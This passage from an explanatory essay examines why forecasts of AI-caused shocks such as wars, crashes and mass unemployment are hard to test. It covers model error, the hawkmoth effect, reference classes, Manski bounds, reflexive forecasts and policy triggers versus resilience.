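These experiments don't prove that the technique never helps. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests gave participants numerical evidence they could assume was accurate, while real intelligence comes from sources of varying reliability. They also cite a 2019 study in which the technique failed to reduce confirmation bias. American and British handbooks nevertheless recommend it.

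Reviews of structured techniques more generally reach a similar conclusion. Dhami and colleagues report critics' concerns that agencies rarely test these techniques rigorously and that warning analysts about one bias can produce its opposite. For example, analysts warned only about overconfidence may become underconfident.

### Training that did improve forecasts

Some training does help. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a course of less than an hour in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments for US intelligence agencies. The course improved accuracy by 6–11% relative to a control group, measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each probability and the outcome. Some forecasters in the tournaments learned to develop scenarios, but Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that their training also taught them to make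 the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts broke.

The tournaments covered events that resolved soon enough to score, so a 6–11% gain may not carry over to a nuclear crisis or an economic collapse without precedent. Averaging forecasts also improves accuracy and takes little effort. In Tetlock's data, the average of the foxes' forecasts was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes, and the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. A team reviewing an AI scenario could have each member write down a probability before and after the discussion, then compare the two averages. If the average probability of war doubled without new evidence, the most likely reason would be the vividness of the story.

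## Why unprecedented events limit these tests

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors they all share. Weather forecasters discover their shared errors within days by comparing their forecasts with the actual weather. Nobody has yet seen AI cause a nuclear war or a depression, so forecasters of AI shocks cannot find their shared errors this way.

### Causes that nobody put in the model

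The shares of variance in a sensitivity analysis add up to 100% however much the model leaves out. Suppose that, in the m × d example, there is an even chance that a new law will halve the use of AI, whatever the values of m and d. Adding the law as a third input changes the shares:

| | Model without the law | Model with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 38% | 29% |
| Adoption alone | 52% | 39% |
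| Law alone | – | 17% |
| Interactions | 10% | 15% |

Nobody could infer the missing 17% from the first column. An analyst can add an allowance for unknown causes, but its size has to come from outside the model. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith warn against mistaking quantities inside a model for quantities in the real world. They write that "until the outcome is known, the ultimate arbiter must be expert judgment" (reproduced in Curry 2019).

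### Small errors in a model's structure

A model can contain the right causes and still connect them slightly wrongly. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A modeller believes that each week's value follows from the last by the rule

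rₜ₊₁ = 4rₜ(1 − rₜ)

The true rule is

rₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × 4rₜ(1 − rₜ) + 0.32 × rₜ(1 − 2rₜ² + rₜ³)

From the same starting value, the two rules never differ by more than half a percentage point after one week. But each week's error feeds into the next. If the pond starts 30% full, the rules give:

| Week | Modeller's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
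| 10 | 4.3% | 34.7% |

Forecasters usually handle systems that are sensitive to starting values by running many nearby values and reporting probabilities. This works if the equation is right. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through both the true equation and the modeller's, and by week 8 the two sets of results did not overlap. The modeller would have called the true outcome almost impossible. When they repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen sets of starting values, the modeller's probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases.

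Forecasts that look nearly right can also be costly. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino with £1 million that set its odds from the modeller's four-week forecasts. The casino went bankrupt within about 40 rounds in every run, and usually within a few, although the gamblers knew no more than it did.

This is structural model error. Unlike a parameter error, it cannot be corrected by changing a parameter's value. The modeller could replace the 4 with any other number and still not get the true rule. Likewise, in the dispute over *AI 2027*, no starting time horizon could make up for a badly chosen growth curve.

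Researchers disagree about how far the pond example generalises. Erica Thompson named the problem the hawkmoth effect, after the better-known butterfly effect, in which a tiny change in starting conditions has large consequences. Frigg and colleagues think it is common in complex systems, though they acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof, and they want modellers to show that their own models are free of it. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), reply that a small structural change can cause large errors but usually doesn't, and that the pond is an unusual example. Frigg and Smith, in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), reject the criticism and restate their claim for models that are structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change in the equations greatly changes the behaviour. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how many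 useful models are unstable.

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, suggests asking whether a conclusion still holds under different assumptions that the evidence supports about as well. In his example from astronomy, a planet that moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus implies a force that weakens with the square of distance, while an ellipse with the sun at its centre implies a force that grows with distance. Astronomers in the seventeenth century could hardly tell the two ellipses apart for a nearly circular orbit, so the orbit's shape was poor evidence for either law.

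Dethier's test also works on economic forecasts. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the fall in labour's share of income passes the test when the elasticity of capital supply changes, but the rise in the average wage fails it. Analysts can use the test without deciding whether an economy behaves like the pond, though someone still has to think of the alternative assumption.

### Risk, uncertainty and the choice of past cases

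In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but the share that burst is nearly constant, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary business cost. Forecasters have no such count for financial crashes caused by AI.

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage argued that people's choices reveal probabilities even without statistics. A minister who refuses to pay $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss acts as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. This is a good reason to state probabilities openly, but it does not make them accurate. One minister can consistently act on 0.5% and another on 20%, with no record of past cases to show which is more accurate.

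Forecasters who want a probability based on data have to choose a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the one they are forecasting. One simple formula, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n cases as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the formula gives a probability of 1/83, or 1.2% a year. A forecaster who instead counted crises between nuclear powers, and found ten, would get 1/12, or 8% per crisis. Classes that match a scenario more closely usually contain fewer cases. The class closest to the border clash is crises in which software recommended the strike. If it has no members yet, the formula gives 1/2, a 50% chance based on no data.

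The same choice underlies disputes about how fast companies will adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. Consumer apps and electricity are both reasonable comparisons for some uses of AI but support very different ranges for d. Sceptics of fast adoption object that signing up for an app differs from reorganising a company around it.

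Experts' ranges can also be too narrow. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of scores on AI tests from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and on some tests the true score fell at the far upper end of their range. In a sensitivity analysis that used those ranges, most runs would have used values that were too low.

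### Reporting bounds instead of a number

When data cannot determine a number, the economist Charles Manski recommends first reporting the range that the data alone support, then showing how each added assumption narrows it. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

Suppose that rapid AI progress has a 20% chance, and that data from past recessions put the chance of 10% unemployment at 1% if progress is slower. The data give no information about unemployment under rapid progress, so that probability, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall chance is

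P = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × q

P therefore lies between 0.8% and 20.8%. The interval is 20 percentage points wide because rapid progress has a 20% chance, and more data on ordinary recessions would not narrow it. If experts judge that q is between 5% and 40%, the interval shrinks to between 1.8% and 8.8%. A reader who distrusts the experts can use the wider interval.

The 20% for rapid progress is a judgment, and so is the assumption that past recessions remain a good guide if progress is slower. Thompson and Smith argue in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that stating such judgments explicitly makes a climate model's results more relevant to policy. Readers who don't see these judgments may mistake the 1% from past recessions for the whole risk.

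### Forecasts without a track record

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right. Sarma and colleagues list several reasons why AGI forecasters cannot yet do so. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival has proved correct, and many early predicted dates have already passed. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

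Success on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. In Steinhardt's experiment, a forecasting website and his own forecasts did best, while the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. AI researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters did not. These results are useful evidence about who predicts test scores well over a year or two, but much weaker evidence about who can predict a depression, which depends on banks and governments as well as AI.

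Forecasters of rare shocks also build a track record very slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives a crash a 10% chance each year and another gives it 1%. The probability of five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the first is right and 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the second is. Five such years would therefore favour the second forecaster by only 1.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 31 years without a crash, and both forecasts would be out of date by then.

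Other sciences partly make up for slow feedback by having many teams check one another. Few teams build models of AGI timelines. Sarma and colleagues found that outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* code, which suggests that more such checks would be worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies they forecast.

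Their own review has an unusual weakness in this respect, because language models from three AI companies (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text. The authors directed the work and disclosed the models' role. In the drafts they found misattributed quotations, papers that did not exist and claims stated more confidently than the sources justified. They checked every reference and noticed no consistent bias, but could not rule out blind spots that the models shared. The review's main criticisms do not depend on trusting the drafting, since readers can check that few groups have tried to replicate the best-known models.

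### Forecasts that change the outcome

Reflexivity makes even a resolved forecast hard to grade. Suppose that a shock has a 40% chance if nobody reacts, and that a published warning of probability p prompts governments to reduce the chance to

0.4 × (1 − p)

Publishing a forecast of 40% makes it wrong, because people believe it and the real chance falls to 24%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 29%, the solution to p = 0.4 × (1 − p).

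Some warnings raise the risk instead. If two rivals read that AI will soon decide wars, each may rush weapons into service before testing them. Suppose the chance of war is 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10% then raises the real chance to 15%, and only a forecast of 20% remains correct after it is published. With banks, a forecast of a run and a forecast of calm can each come true, because depositors who expect a run will cause one by withdrawing their money, and those who expect calm will leave it in the bank.

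Sarma and colleagues cite Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip as a forecast that people worked to fulfil. It became a target for the whole industry, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI could have a similar effect by attracting money and talent to AI, and a forecast of slow progress could discourage investment.

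A predicted shock's failure to happen is weak evidence against the model that predicted it. But forecasters who were wrong can use this as an excuse. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Some countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that the danger had been exaggerated, although those countries benefited from software that others had repaired. Comparing places that responded differently is a fairer test of a forecast than checking whether the disaster happened.

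When a predicted shock doesn't happen, forecasters can claim that a response prevented it. That excuse is harder to use if they wrote down in advance who would have to do what to prevent the shock. If Citrini's scenario doesn't happen after governments introduce large income payments, the payments may have prevented it, but if it doesn't happen and there was no such response, the scenario probably had a flaw.

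### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Without outcomes to check forecasts against, people are often reassured when several models agree. Agreement is stronger evidence if the models' errors are independent. Suppose a shock has a 20% prior probability, and each of three models predicts it 80% of the time when it is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't. If their errors are independent and all three predict the shock, the odds rise from 1:4 by a factor of (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19, and the probability becomes 83%. If a shared assumption makes the models always agree, the second and third add no evidence, so the factor is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the probability is only 40%.

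Dethier quotes an example of such a shared error from a paper by Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth. Newton's theory mispredicts the orbit of Mercury, and comparing Newtonian models with one another would not reveal the error. Dethier replies that the error is tiny, about a fortieth of the moon's apparent width after a century. Shared errors are harmful only when they are large enough to change a decision, but agreement among the models cannot show how large they are.

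Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a strong signal because the methods are independent, but warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce the same errors. Survey respondents and traders can also read the computing models, so part of the agreement may be one argument counted several times. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts, all of which shortened their estimates in recent years. It finds none of the forecasts especially reliable and concludes that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

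Analysts can look for this dependence by changing a shared assumption in every model at once. If all the results move together, they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Agreement is more informative when the models differ on the disputed point, such as whether layoffs reduce total spending.

### Acting before anyone knows

Despite these limits, the tests can inform many decisions that don't require a precise probability for the whole scenario. If the shock would cost $100 billion, for example, the interval from 0.8% to 20.8% gives an expected loss between $0.8 billion and $20.8 billion. On this measure, a safeguard that would prevent the whole loss is worth buying at $0.5 billion but not at $25 billion. The government needs a better estimate only if the price falls between the two bounds.

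Forecasters can also check the early parts of a scenario long before its end. Nobody will know until 2028 whether Citrini's crash happens, but surveys of hiring and AI use can test its first steps every few months. Grading these steps takes care because a forecast can be partly right or open to more than one reading. The State of AI Report graded ten of its one-year forecasts from 2025 and counted two hits, three misses and five partial successes. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and one of its grades depends on how broadly the reader takes his claim that frontier AI would remain proprietary. The claim holds for the very best models, but the scorecard reads it more broadly because the essay's policy conclusions depend on the broader reading.

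A correct early prediction supports a scenario's later steps only if the early and later steps share causes. Correctly predicting how many companies adopt AI in 2027 is some evidence for a scenario's forecast of layoffs in 2028, but hardly any for its forecast of whether a mortgage market would collapse.

Governments can also tie their plans to observable triggers. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each trigger to its policy, with new security measures when a dangerous ability first appears in a test and help for workers when job losses or falling wages appear in the data. They advise against automatic "trip wires" because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without governments greatly changing course. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues think a trigger should start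 a reassessment rather than dictate the response.

A trigger also has to come early enough. Suppose that job losses caused by AI double every six months, and that a government wants help in place before they reach 8% of the workforce. If it needs three years to pass a law and set up the programme, it must start six doublings earlier, when losses are 0.125%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in unemployment. If the law already exists and payments take only six months to begin, the government can wait until losses reach 4%. Sarma and colleagues likewise want governments to build the means of helping workers in advance but use them only after seeing the effects. These delays are a good argument for making some responses automatic, at least where delay would do more harm than a false alarm.

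Besides triggers, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures and favouring investments that are useful in most of them, such as technical expertise in government and independent testing of AI systems. They consider the argument that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much, but point out that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Spending on speculative dangers also leaves less money for present ones.

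In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

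The two approaches overlap, since a hotline between nuclear powers or a larger unemployment fund would fit either. Resilience has an advantage against causes nobody has listed. A bank with more capital can absorb a loss whether it comes from a crash in AI shares, mass layoffs or something no tester imagined. But someone must still decide how severe a shock the capital should cover, and capital does little to stop a false alarm from starting a war.

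Both approaches also need time. Sarma and colleagues accept that if human-level AI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready. Kapoor and colleagues have reason to expect more time, because they think organisations will be slow to change how they work. But the same slowness could affect the governments and regulators that would have to build resilience, which would delay the reforms Kapoor and colleagues want.
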